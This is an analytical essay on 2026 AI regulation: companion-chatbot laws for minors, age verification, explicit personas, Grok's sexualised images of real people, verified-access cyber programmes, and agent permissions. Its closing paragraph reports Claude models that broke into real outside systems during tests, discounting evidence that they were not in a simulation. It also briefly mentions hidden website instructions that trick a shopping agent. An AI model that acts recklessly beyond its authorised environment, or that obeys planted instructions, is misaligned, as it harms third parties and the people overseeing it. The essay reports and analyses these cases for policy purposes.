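California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. When a company knew that a user was a minor, it had to tell the user that the chatbot was AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, replaces these duties with much more detailed ones. The new law keeps SB 243's rules for users of all ages, such as the requirement for a protocol for suicidal users.

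The repeal takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the new protections for children don't start until 1 July. For those six months, California's companion law will apparently require less for children than it did in 2026.

Under SB 1119, a company must either determine each user's age or treat everyone as a child. For apps, the age will usually come from the phone, because another California law requires operating systems to ask for the user's age at account setup and to pass apps an age group: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. Most adults will therefore not have to do anything extra.

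When a chatbot runs in a web browser, the company may get no age signal. It must then follow a standard from California's social media law, for which the attorney general proposed regulations in May 2026. These would allow facial estimation, government ID and cryptographic proofs of age, but not self-declaration. California would therefore accept a birth date typed into a phone but not one typed into a website. Colorado's new chatbot law also requires age estimation, and Eichen and Leong expect largely the same methods to satisfy both states.

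By default, chatbots don't remember children's earlier conversations or send them push notifications. The default time limits are one hour at a stretch and two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings, so they stay in place for a teenager whose parents won't sign up. The daily limit covers all of one company's chatbots together, but a child who reaches it can open another company's app. Buyers of cold medicine got around purchase limits in a similar way, by going to another pharmacy, when each pharmacy kept its own logbook.

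Companies that admit children must also assess the risks before releasing a new chatbot and publish a child safety policy. Independent audits start by 2029 and recur every two years, but companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. This exemption may cover many small companion apps, including some of those whose design most encourages attachment. The attorney general receives a summary of each audit and can demand the full report only for cause. Earlier drafts, posted on the news site CalMatters, would have given the attorney general the full audit reports and required an annual public report on them.

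A company that bars minors avoids nearly all of these requirements. It only has to check ages and publish how it does so. This gives companies a reason to shut teenagers out of a whole product instead of building a safer version for them. Teenagers could end up worse off if they move to a service that ignores California law.

### Asking a chatbot to remember a death

Suppose a 16-year-old and an adult each tell a general-purpose chatbot that their mother has died, and ask it to remember this so they won't have to explain it again. The company has not checked the adult's age.

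In New York, both get the same treatment. The chatbot can discuss the death during that session, for up to 12 hours, but the next morning it must behave as if the user had never mentioned it. The rule makes no exception for their request to be remembered. The adult can restore the memory by passing an age check, but the 16-year-old can't, and neither the surviving parent nor the company can restore it for them. Even expressing sympathy is awkward, because "I'm so sorry" might suggest that the chatbot has feelings.

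California's law covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It may not apply to general chatbots, but Eichen and Leong think it will probably cover some of them, because the definition depends on what a system can do rather than what its maker designed it for.

If the law does apply, the Californian 16-year-old can reopen the saved conversation, provided the company does not use it to build a lasting profile of them. The company may leave memory on for 16- and 17-year-olds if it has effective safeguards, such as one that stops the chatbot from returning to subjects the company considers risky, which might well include grief. If memory is off, a parent with a linked account can turn it on. A 15-year-old would need the parent's permission regardless of the company's safeguards.

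An adult in California will probably notice no difference in an app, because the phone identifies them as an adult. On a website, a company that has chosen to treat everyone as a child will keep memory off until it knows the user is an adult.

California's approach seems better for both the grieving adult and the 16-year-old. In the British trial of warm and cold chatbots, memory had little effect on attachment, so New York is making the adult prove their age to avoid a risk for which there is little evidence. The trial lasted only four weeks and included no children, which is a reason for caution about the 16-year-old but hardly justifies the burden on the adult.

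### Tutors, praise and the definition problem

The Business Council objected that the bill would cover homework tools, language apps and aids for disabled people, which it said do not pose the dangers of a companion chatbot. One of its examples was an AI tutor that tells a child, "I think you did a great job on that answer." The council also argued that poorer pupils would lose the most, because they use such tools in place of private tutors.

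The memo criticized an earlier version of the bill. Lawmakers later dropped two of the provisions it objected to: a ban on chatbots calling themselves "I" and a right for injured users to sue. But the law is about as broad as the draft, because lawmakers changed the term "advanced chatbot" to "covered AI companion" and kept almost the same definition.

The tutor's praise could still break New York's law in two ways, as a personal opinion and as flattery. California's wording works better for this example, because "great job" is not out of proportion to a correct answer. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told LaCasse that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. A company that risks $25,000 per violation will probably avoid anything close to prohibited behaviour, so children who need encouragement may get none from their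 tutor.

State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, the bill's sponsor, has defended it mainly by stressing the danger. She argued in the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots* that every delay leaves more children vulnerable to exploitation, which is a reason to act quickly but not a response to the point about tutors.

The better defence of the broad definition is that people use general chatbots for company. Adam Raine talked to ChatGPT, a general assistant, and most British adults who turn to AI for company also use a general system. A law that covered only products sold as companions would miss most of this use. It would also encourage companies to relabel their products or lobby for exceptions. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies are trying to shape state rules so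 that some of their key products are exempt. New York was therefore right to cover general chatbots, but it described the unsafe features too loosely.

Others would drop age checks altogether. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the technology think tank ITIF, calls age verification and blanket bans ineffective ideas borrowed from social media law. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms, and warns that differing state laws will make compliance harder. That warning is reasonable, since Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. However, parental controls help only children whose parents use them, and a company cannot apply them by default unless it has some idea which users are children.

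### Other ways to draw the line

A bill in Congress would go further than either state. The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026), known as the GUARD Act, would ban AI companions for minors. It would also impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexual conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from the bill sponsor's office. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously in April 2026 and reported it to the full Senate in May, but it has not become law.

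The digital rights group EFF argued that the GUARD Act's original definition of a companion was so ambiguous that it could extend beyond general assistants such as ChatGPT, and that overcautious companies might block young people from other tools as well. Parents could not consent on a child's behalf, and a user wrongly classed as a minor had no right of appeal. EFF considers the revised definition narrower but still unclear in borderline cases. The Senate Commerce Committee has advanced a competing measure, the CHATBOT Act, along with other child-safety bills. According to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, these bills are likely to clash with a package that the House has already passed, which several senators have called "toothless".

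Australia regulates companion chatbots through an industry code under its Online Safety Act, which the eSafety Commissioner administers. Fraser and colleagues rate the code's limits on access and content as strong and its accountability rules as very strong, but want it to do more about harmful relationships between chatbots and users. New York's approach is almost the opposite, with detailed rules on how a chatbot may relate to a child but no audits of compliance.

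In December 2025, China's internet regulator issued draft rules on human-like AI services that would have required a guardian's consent before a child used an AI for emotional companionship. The companies behind three Chinese chatbots withdrew the chatbots' agent services early, which suggests that a restriction can change what companies offer before anyone enforces it.

Character.AI set an age limit before any of the 2026 laws. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that the company promised to identify users under 18 by 25 November 2025 and bar them from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Megan Garcia, whose son Sewell Setzer had used the service, called the age check "meaningless" unless the company explained how it would work. Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project objected that the limit did not change the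 company's incentives, since the same designs can manipulate adults.

A year later, there is little public evidence about whether those teenagers now spend that time with friends, alone, or on a companion app with weaker safeguards.

### A duty of care for every user

Jain's point about adults applies to any age gate, which doesn't protect people once they have passed it. If a 50-year-old man has proved his age, talks to a companion chatbot for nine hours a day and has stopped seeing his friends, neither New York's age rules nor California's would restrict anything the chatbot does with him.

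Fraser and colleagues propose a general duty of care that would cover such a case. They sort existing measures into "locks and blocks" (such as age gates and content filters), rules about harmful relationships, and accountability procedures (such as risk assessments). They think good regulation needs all three, but that all three together are still not enough. Harms such as dependence emerge from billions of ordinary conversations, so legislators cannot predict them precisely. Companies are also gaining control over people's intimate lives, and a list of specific risks does little to limit that power. An open-ended duty would require a company to respond to the man's isolation if it could see the pattern in its own records, whether or not a statute mentioned isolation.

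Drafts of California's SB 1119 would have similarly required a company to ensure that its chatbot did not pose an unreasonable risk of certain harms to minors. The final act dropped this duty but still requires companies to reasonably mitigate the risks that their own assessments identify. This is weaker because a company does not have to mitigate a risk that its assessment missed. A harmed child can sue over failures in the crisis protocol, default settings and several other protections, but not over a company's failure to mitigate the risks it identified.

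Companies may not learn what an open-ended duty requires until a court decides a case, perhaps years after the harm. Judges would also have little evidence about what counts as reasonable care in a simulated friendship. Legislators can reduce the uncertainty by banning clearly bad practices, such as making users feel guilty for saying goodbye, and using the duty to cover harms that nobody foresaw. For adults, such a duty is less paternalistic than an access rule, because they can keep their companion while the company has to treat them better.

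## Should unfiltered personas be for verified adults only?

Companies and users call at least three kinds of AI content "unfiltered". Of these, only sexual role-play between an adult and a fictional character is well suited to an age gate, because the main people to keep out are children. A character that abuses the user is a harder case, because it can hurt a vulnerable adult as badly as a teenager. Sexual images of real people who have not consented harm the people pictured, whatever the user's age.

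The third kind also includes some invented people. The regulator Ofcom (2026) points out that in Britain it is illegal to possess a sexual image of a child even if the image is artificial, so calling a character fictional does not make every picture of it lawful.

### ChatGPT's adult mode

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer "erotica for verified adults" from December, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT’s Hail Mary*. OpenAI postponed the launch to early 2026, then put it on hold indefinitely in March. It wanted to do long-term research on explicit conversations and emotional attachment first, according to The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). The feature still had no launch date in September, when the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the existing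 limits on erotica remained in place.

Several problems held the project back. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that engineers struggled to retrain models built to avoid sexual content. Models trained on datasets with such content also produced scenes of bestiality and incest that were hard to filter out. Some investors thought the likely profit was too small to justify the risk to OpenAI's reputation. OpenAI's wellbeing advisers had unanimously opposed the plan in January, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting.

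Adult mode would have offered only text at launch, a sensible limit because it would have kept the feature away from photographs of real people.

### Predicting who is an adult

OpenAI has used software to predict users' ages since January 2026. Its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists some of the signals: how long the account has existed, when and how the person uses it, and the age they gave. A help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics they talk about. Users get a restricted version if the software predicts they are under 18 or if their age remains uncertain. OpenAI relaunched this version in August as ChatGPT for Teens. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the chatbot should avoid romantic language and sexual role-play with teenagers.

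A prediction can override the birth date that a user typed in. It can also change, so an adult may lose the full version after months of using it. OpenAI then emails the user, inviting them to verify their age through Persona, an outside company. Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. It passes OpenAI a date of birth or an estimated age, and deletes the selfie or document within seven days. After verification, OpenAI stops predicting the user's age. Until the user verifies their age, the account keeps working with the teen restrictions, so a mistake inconveniences an adult much less than a lockout would.

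Neither the announcement nor the help page gives an error rate. The Decoder reports that the system at times classed about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so about 12 million could have passed as adults. The Next Web reports an error rate of about 10% in internal tests but does not separate minors classed as adults from adults classed as minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were wrongly placed in the teen version and thought that proving their age would invade their privacy. The reported rates date from March 2026 or earlier, and OpenAI may have improved the system since.

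Altman promised erotica for verified adults, but age prediction only estimates whether a user is an adult. OpenAI could require a Persona check from each person who turns the feature on. Adults who never want erotica would not have to verify their age, and the 12 million minors would face a second barrier. If the Persona check missed a tenth of minors, and its errors were independent of the first check's, only 1.2% would pass both. The real share would probably be higher, because a mature 17-year-old may pass both and a determined one can ask an older friend to pose for the selfie. A document with a matching selfie would be a better test than a selfie alone, because facial estimation is poor at distinguishing 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds.

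Sorting users correctly also achieves little if the restricted version does not work. Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews media for families, tested ChatGPT for Teens and found that its guardrails did not work as promised (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*).

### Sexual role-play with fictional characters

"We are not the elected moral police of the world," Altman wrote in defence of the plan. An adult may buy an explicit novel or write one, and role-play with a chatbot is a mixture of the two. It may also be the safest way for some people to explore their sexuality, such as a man in a town where being open about it would be dangerous. On Mill's view, it should be allowed because the only person at risk is a competent adult who has chosen to do it.

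But unlike a novel, a chatbot replies and adapts to each reader. It is also available at any hour, so it could create a dependence that books do not. OpenAI's advisers raised this objection. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's staff also worried about compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme content, and the loss of real romantic relationships.

Nobody seems to have tested these fears properly. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited a lack of hard data when it halted the project. The closest test is the British trial of warm and cold chatbots, which found no average effect on emotional health. But it did not test sexual role-play, which might create stronger attachments.

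A company could fairly test the effects of unfiltered personas by recruiting adults who already want them, giving half access immediately and the rest after six months, and comparing the two groups' relationships, sleep and time online.

Until someone runs that trial, there is too little evidence of harm to justify excluding adults, though caution is reason enough to exclude children. It is therefore reasonable for New York to require companies to check a user's age before providing explicit output, even though other parts of that law are unreasonable. OpenAI is also free to stay out of this business, just as a bookshop can choose not to stock erotica. But smaller companies under less scrutiny already serve the market, according to The Next Web, and adults who want explicit role-play will find it there, as will some teenagers.

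Regulators can at least make such companies check ages. In September 2026 Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for not answering a formal request for information. The site has introduced checks. Ofcom has also begun investigating Novi, which runs a companion chatbot, over the same duty to check ages, according to GRC Report's *Ofcom Turns Up the Heat on AI & Platform Safety*.

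### Characters that abuse the user

In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added animated companions to the app for its chatbot, Grok. One, Ani, is a flirtatious anime character with a sexual mode, and an age gate makes sense for her for the same reasons it does for written erotica. Another was a red panda with a foul-mouthed version that insulted users and talked about violence. Plenty of adults would find that funny, and adults also enjoy horror films and cruel villains. A chatbot that could play only kind people would be useless for most drama.

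The danger depends less on the user's age than on their state of mind and on what the character urges them to do. A suicidal 40-year-old would pass an age check. One of OpenAI's advisers warned about this combination of a vulnerable user and a harmful character, saying that adult mode could become a "sexy suicide coach".

Rules about what the character does would protect people better than limiting unfiltered personas to verified adults. A villain can threaten another character in the story, but no persona should encourage the user to hurt themselves or another real person. The chatbot's response to a user in crisis should also work in every mode, including "unfiltered" ones, because a few adults badly need that safeguard even though most never notice it.

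Critics also fear that abusive role-play normalises abuse. Someone who spends every evening humiliating a character that never objects may come to expect a partner to accept the same treatment, or may keep the behaviour within the fiction, as most readers of crime novels do. Without a study that follows users over time, this concern is too speculative to justify forbidding adults this kind of role-play. It is still a fair reason to keep the material away from a 13-year-old who has never had a relationship to compare it with. An age gate is therefore worth having for abusive characters, in addition to the rules on conduct.

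### Grok and photographs of real people

Around the start of 2026, people on Musk's social network, X, began asking Grok to edit photographs of women and children to show them undressed or in sexual poses. Nolan (2026) reports that researchers found Grok producing thousands of non-consensual sexualised images an hour. On 9 January, xAI limited Grok's image generation and editing on X to paying subscribers.

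Payment is a weak test of age, because a child can use a parent's card and many teenagers have their own debit cards. It is an even worse test of intent, because a man who wants to humiliate his former girlfriend may be willing to pay for a month's subscription. xAI's restriction to paying users mostly excluded people who wanted harmless images for free. It also gave the company a financial interest in the feature that had caused the trouble.

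The best argument for a paywall is that it makes users traceable. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's Grok restricts AI image generation on X* notes that card details link use of the tool to a person's identity. That could help the police after a crime, and it may deter people who expect the police to pursue them. But many users had been making their requests in public posts, so being seen did not worry them much.

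TechSpot reported that people who did not pay could still get around the limit by making images in the separate Grok app. The limit may still have done some good, since the app does not post its pictures publicly and a victim suffers more when an image spreads, but it gave the person in the photograph no say in whether somebody made the image.

The issue is consent, and a user's age or payment doesn't show whether the person in the picture gave it. The simplest remedy is to refuse all requests to sexualise photographs of real people. A company could make an exception for adults who upload pictures of themselves and verify them by matching the photograph to a live selfie, but the benefit seems too small to justify the risk of mistakes.

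By 15 January, X had told Ofcom that it had taken measures to stop the Grok account on X from creating intimate images of people (Ofcom, 2026). These measures don't seem to have been enough. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation that found Grok still making sexualised images even when users told it the subjects had not consented.

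### What the regulators could reach

Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. The European Commission began its own on 26 January, and Britain's data protection regulator opened one on 3 February into whether X and xAI had used personal data lawfully. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom also announced a behavioural audit, in which its researchers would test X and Grok using accounts it controlled.

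Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) also reports that, under certain conditions, users who had not proved their age could still see pornography on X. X fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it, and in October the regulator set that part of the case aside without making a finding. Nine months after opening the investigation, Ofcom was still examining whether X had done enough about illegal images. Legal procedure explains some of the difference in speed, but an age gate is also easier to fix. An engineer can apply one rule to every unverified account, while a system that stops illegal images has to assess each request and each picture.

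In September, Ofcom (2026) also warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading on their services. Such measures are more useful to a victim than any check on who may use the tool, although they take effect after someone has made the image.

The separate Grok app exposed a gap in the law. In February, Ofcom explained that when a chatbot creates images without searching the internet, the Online Safety Act generally covers them only if they are pornographic or if users can share them with one another on the service. If they are pornographic, the company must check users' ages. Ofcom could therefore ask whether the app kept children away from pornography, but it could not investigate the app for making illegal images of real people. On 6 February, creating or requesting such an image became a crime in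 Britain, which let the police pursue the user but gave Ofcom no new power over the company whose software made the image.

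## When should an AI agent's actions need a verified user?

A company should verify its users when an AI agent's action is dangerous mainly because of what the user may intend. For example, someone who asks an agent to probe a bank's computers for weaknesses may work for the bank or want to rob it. OpenAI and Anthropic already verify users for this kind of work. Verification helps much less when an agent misunderstands an honest request, which is the more likely problem with shopping, sending email or tidying up files.

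### Checking the user instead of the request

Defenders and attackers make much the same requests, so a company that judges only the request can't block attackers without also hampering defenders such as Hugging Face's staff. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* announced a trial in which the company would check the user instead. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* describes this approach as focusing less on what models can do and more on who gets to use them.

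*Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Covino and colleagues, 2025), a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, had earlier called this idea "differential access". A developer would promote wide access to low-risk cyber capabilities, limit riskier ones to chosen users and deny access to the most dangerous by default. Even under the strictest approach, defenders would get priority so that they could prepare before attackers obtained similar capabilities.

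This partly answers the concern, based on Commey's model, that a restriction can hold back defenders more than sophisticated attackers. But it works only if defenders can get access, and in June 2026 Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. A scheme for a few dozen large companies can protect widely used software, but it doesn't directly help a hospital with two security staff.

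### Getting into Daybreak

OpenAI's scheme is now called Daybreak. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026), it launched in May and gained two tiers, Blue and Red, in August. Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI's help page sets out the steps:

1. The applicant must be at least 18 and have an eligible paid plan.
2. They turn on stricter account security by registering at least two ways to sign in. One must be a physical security key, a small device whose contents nobody can copy. Passwords and codes sent by text message stop working.
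3. They save a set of recovery keys and sign in again. Someone who later loses these as well as every way to sign in may lose the account for good.
4. They prove their identity.
5. They choose which physical key to use for Daybreak.
6. OpenAI reviews the application, and can still refuse it.

Daybreak isn't available in every region. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting page, approval isn't permanent. A user who turns off the stricter security, or no longer has a qualifying key on the account, can lose access and must then prove their identity again. OpenAI has also removed some individuals after finding a fault in its verification process, and told them to reapply.

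The physical key mainly protects against theft, because a stolen password alone isn't enough to take over a verified account. It is a much weaker defence against the AI equivalent of a straw purchase, because a willing user can lend the key or type in a friend's requests.

Approval takes effect only once the user switches Daybreak on. Blue then makes several models refuse fewer security requests, including GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. But in OpenAI's list from late November 2026, two newer models, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, relax their ordinary safeguards only under Red. Only organisations can apply for Red, which also gives access to models specialised for security work. One of these, GPT-6 Cyber, needs a further approval. The tier a person needs therefore depends on how capable the model is, as well as on the job.

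In both tiers, users may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and they may not pass their access on to customers. A model can't easily verify who owns a system, so the first rule depends heavily on users' honesty and on OpenAI detecting violations.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic began with a much smaller group. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in April that 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would use Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. More than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic did not plan to make it generally available, because the model could find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled people.

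In October, Anthropic combined Glasswing with a separate scheme for vetted security teams. The company's general models still block most cyber work, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The table shows the new scheme's three tiers, as Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes them.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers | Main checks and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
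| Defense | Individuals and organisations with paid access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming that flaws are real | Proof of identity or business registration; secure sign-in |
| Red Team | Organisations | Authorised attempts to break into systems, and building the tools for them | Background checks; proof of expertise; up to 75 users |
| Specialized | Organisations authorised to test critical systems, such as power grids | The riskiest authorised tests | In-depth review with the US government; up to 25 users |

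Some actions stay blocked in every tier, including mass destruction of data, extortion, election interference and damage to the physical world. Any request in which the user states a malicious purpose also stays blocked. Safeguards in other fields, such as biology, don't change.

Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, although some organisations are exempt. OpenAI treats data retention as a separate matter from Daybreak. Anthropic's rule is better for safety, because a company that keeps no record of what verified users do will struggle to find out that one of them lied. The rule also places a greater burden on users, whose conversations may describe unfixed security flaws in their own systems.

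According to an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page, the company considers whether an applicant organisation might pass the capabilities on, or whether someone could compel it to give access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A gun permit involves no comparable judgement about who might later pressure the buyer.

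### A licence from a private company

These schemes are more like Europe's licences for explosives precursors than American pharmacies' checks on pseudoephedrine buyers. The AI companies verify identity, as a pharmacist does, but they also ask what applicants do and why they need access. Applicants for Anthropic's Specialized access must explain what they cannot do in the Red Team tier, much as a European official asks whether a weaker chemical would work.

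Unlike an authority that issues handgun permits, an AI company can keep monitoring a verified user and cut off access immediately. But a user banned by one company can apply to another, which may never learn of the ban unless the companies share information, as American pharmacies do about pseudoephedrine sales.

The companies also have wide discretion. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. One of the factors OpenAI considers is an applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which concerns usefulness more than danger. An honest newcomer could do badly on that criterion. It also seems to conflict with what OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters: "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers".

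### Thousands of flaws, 217 repairs

Verified users have found many software flaws. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Glasswing partners found and verified at least 129,000 between April and July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the flaws were rated critical or high severity. The partners' figure comes from a survey of only some of the partners, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times as large.

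Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws, which is a separate count from the partners' survey. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports his finding that in early November the ledger held 5,276 distinct flaws that reviewers had confirmed, with 217, about 4%, listed as fixed.

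Timing explains part of this. Researchers conventionally wait 90 days before publishing a flaw so that its owner can fix it first, and Anthropic warned in May that public disclosures would therefore lag behind discoveries. Anthropic had added nearly two thirds of the ledger's entries since September. But the ledger recorded only 15 new fixes in that time, so owners weren't fixing the older flaws quickly either. Partners may also have fixed many flaws in their own software without telling anyone, and the ledger wouldn't include those fixes.

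Much of the work falls on open-source maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used tool cURL, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 described no vulnerability and six were confirmed as low severity. One project may not be typical, but every false alarm takes time a maintainer could have spent on a real flaw. Anthropic has the same difficulty. By October it had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws but reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. Anthropic (2026) conceded that month that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

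These figures show that defenders used the access, but they don't measure misuse and would be just as high if a hundred criminals had also passed the check. To show whether verification keeps attackers out, the companies could publish how often they catch verified and unverified users attempting something malicious. Independent testers could also apply with false credentials, much as American states send teenagers to try to buy tobacco. A fall in attacks that used Claude or ChatGPT would be weaker evidence, because criminals can switch to an open-weight model that is only a few months behind.

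Even a good check may let through too many criminals. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 100 of them are criminals, and the check stops 90% of the criminals. The ten who get through would do little harm if they were buying cold medicine from a pharmacy, but they could do great damage with a tool for hacking hospitals. That is a good reason to limit the number of users in the upper tiers and to block the most destructive actions for all of them.

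### Washington's customer lists

In June 2026 the US government began to choose AI companies' customers itself. The Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline to comply. Two weeks later, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), the administration let a small group of defenders and infrastructure companies use Mythos 5 again. On the same day, OpenAI announced that only customers the administration had approved, roughly 20 in all, could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI complied, but said that this process should not become "the long-term default".

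The government's role then grew. Two anonymous sources told the broadcaster CNBC that officials were now deciding which companies could use the models (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). The government had to approve the partner lists for both Glasswing and Daybreak. The White House called participation voluntary.

There is a reasonable case for involving the government in access decisions, because officials may know which companies foreign spies have infiltrated, and an AI company does not. Leaving these decisions to the businesses that sell the product is also uncomfortable. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that security companies now compete partly on their access to models, so a company that is refused access can lose customers as well as defences.

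But anyone who issues licences should publish the criteria. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalised its framework for testing advanced models in August but has not released it. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes confusion about a "trusted partner" programme, which lets companies use the most advanced models before the public can. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained in June that the administration was choosing company by company, without law, process or oversight.

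Even New York's old rule on carrying guns was better than an unpublished standard, because applicants knew the standard and could ask a court to review a refusal. A company rejected under an unpublished standard can't tell whether it looked dangerous or just lacked political connections in Washington, and outsiders can't check whether the list makes anyone safer.

### Agents that shop, write and delete

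Far more people will let an agent book a train, answer email or reorganise a folder than will ask one to test a power grid. A company could require users to hold a licence, ask for approval of each action, cap what the agent can spend, or widen its permissions as it builds a record of safe use.

A licence is worth requiring when a user might harm other people with an agent. Someone who wants to send 50,000 messages could be running a fraud, and a verified identity would make them traceable. The company can ask for verification at that point without asking everyone else for it. For a person ordering groceries, a licence is mostly a nuisance. The shopper means no harm, and a passport check won't stop the agent from buying 40 lemons instead of four. It also won't help if hidden instructions on a website trick the agent into paying the wrong seller, because the check identifies the shopper, not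 the person who wrote the instructions.

When an action requires approval, the agent prepares the payment or message, shows it to the user and waits for permission to send it. This works well when requests are rare, but someone who has to approve 200 steps a day will soon start approving them without reading.

Suppose one of those 200 actions would do harm. If the user reads only one request in five, they have a 20% chance of catching it. Now suppose the agent asks only about the ten actions that are hardest to undo. If the harmful action has an 80% chance of being among the ten, and the user is 90% likely to spot it there, the chance of catching it is

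0.8 × 0.9 = 72%

These numbers are made up, but they illustrate how asking less often can protect people better. An agent should always need permission to delete the only copy of a file, but not to move a file to another folder. The wording of the request also matters. Users will probably approve a prompt that only says "Continue?", whereas "Pay £480 to a seller you have never used" at least gives them details to check.

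Spending caps protect people who aren't paying attention. Like a small pack of paracetamol, a cap limits how much damage one bad decision can do. It has to cover the total, because an agent with a limit of £50 per purchase might split a £200 order into four, with no intention of cheating, just to finish the job. It should also cover all of a user's agents together. Otherwise

largest possible loss = number of agents × daily cap × days until someone notices

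Someone with five agents, each limited to £100 a day, who looks at the bank account once a week could lose £3,500.

Caps work well for money because it is easy to count. They work less well for messages, because one email to the wrong person can reveal a medical diagnosis or lose someone a job. For files, a backup is more useful than a limit on deletions. The best arrangement for ordinary purchases is probably for the agent to pay small sums on its own and ask before exceeding the cap, as with contactless bank cards.

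### Utah's first 500 acne patients

An agent's permissions can also widen with experience, as a teenage driver's do. Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) describes a Utah pilot that takes this approach, in which Nolla Health's AI issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

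How much would a perfect start prove? If physicians find no serious errors among the first *n* patients, the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with that result, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*

That is about 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. So even after 500 patients without a mistake, the AI might give a seriously wrong prescription to six people in every thousand. This is tolerable for acne creams, because a bad choice usually causes irritated skin or a wasted month. The same record would be far too weak for isotretinoin, the acne drug that causes birth defects. Isotretinoin is not on the list because patients swallow it.

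The weekly sample has to be big enough to find problems. If 1% of prescriptions are wrong, a sample of 50 has only about a 40% chance of including at least one of them. A regulator should also require a low error rate before opening each stage, not just a total of 100 patients.

Unlike a teenage driver, an agent can change overnight if the company replaces the model that runs it. After a major update, the physician should go back to approving prescriptions in advance until the new version has a record of its own. A good record in one task is also weak evidence of reliability in another, so an agent should not be given control of a pension because it has booked 500 trains without trouble.

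Patients in Utah's pilot don't need a licence to use the AI. The state is testing the agent rather than the user, so the pilot is more like approving a new medicine than writing a prescription.

### Authorised users and reckless agents

Anthropic's own tests show why checking the user is not enough. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were working in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but it found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

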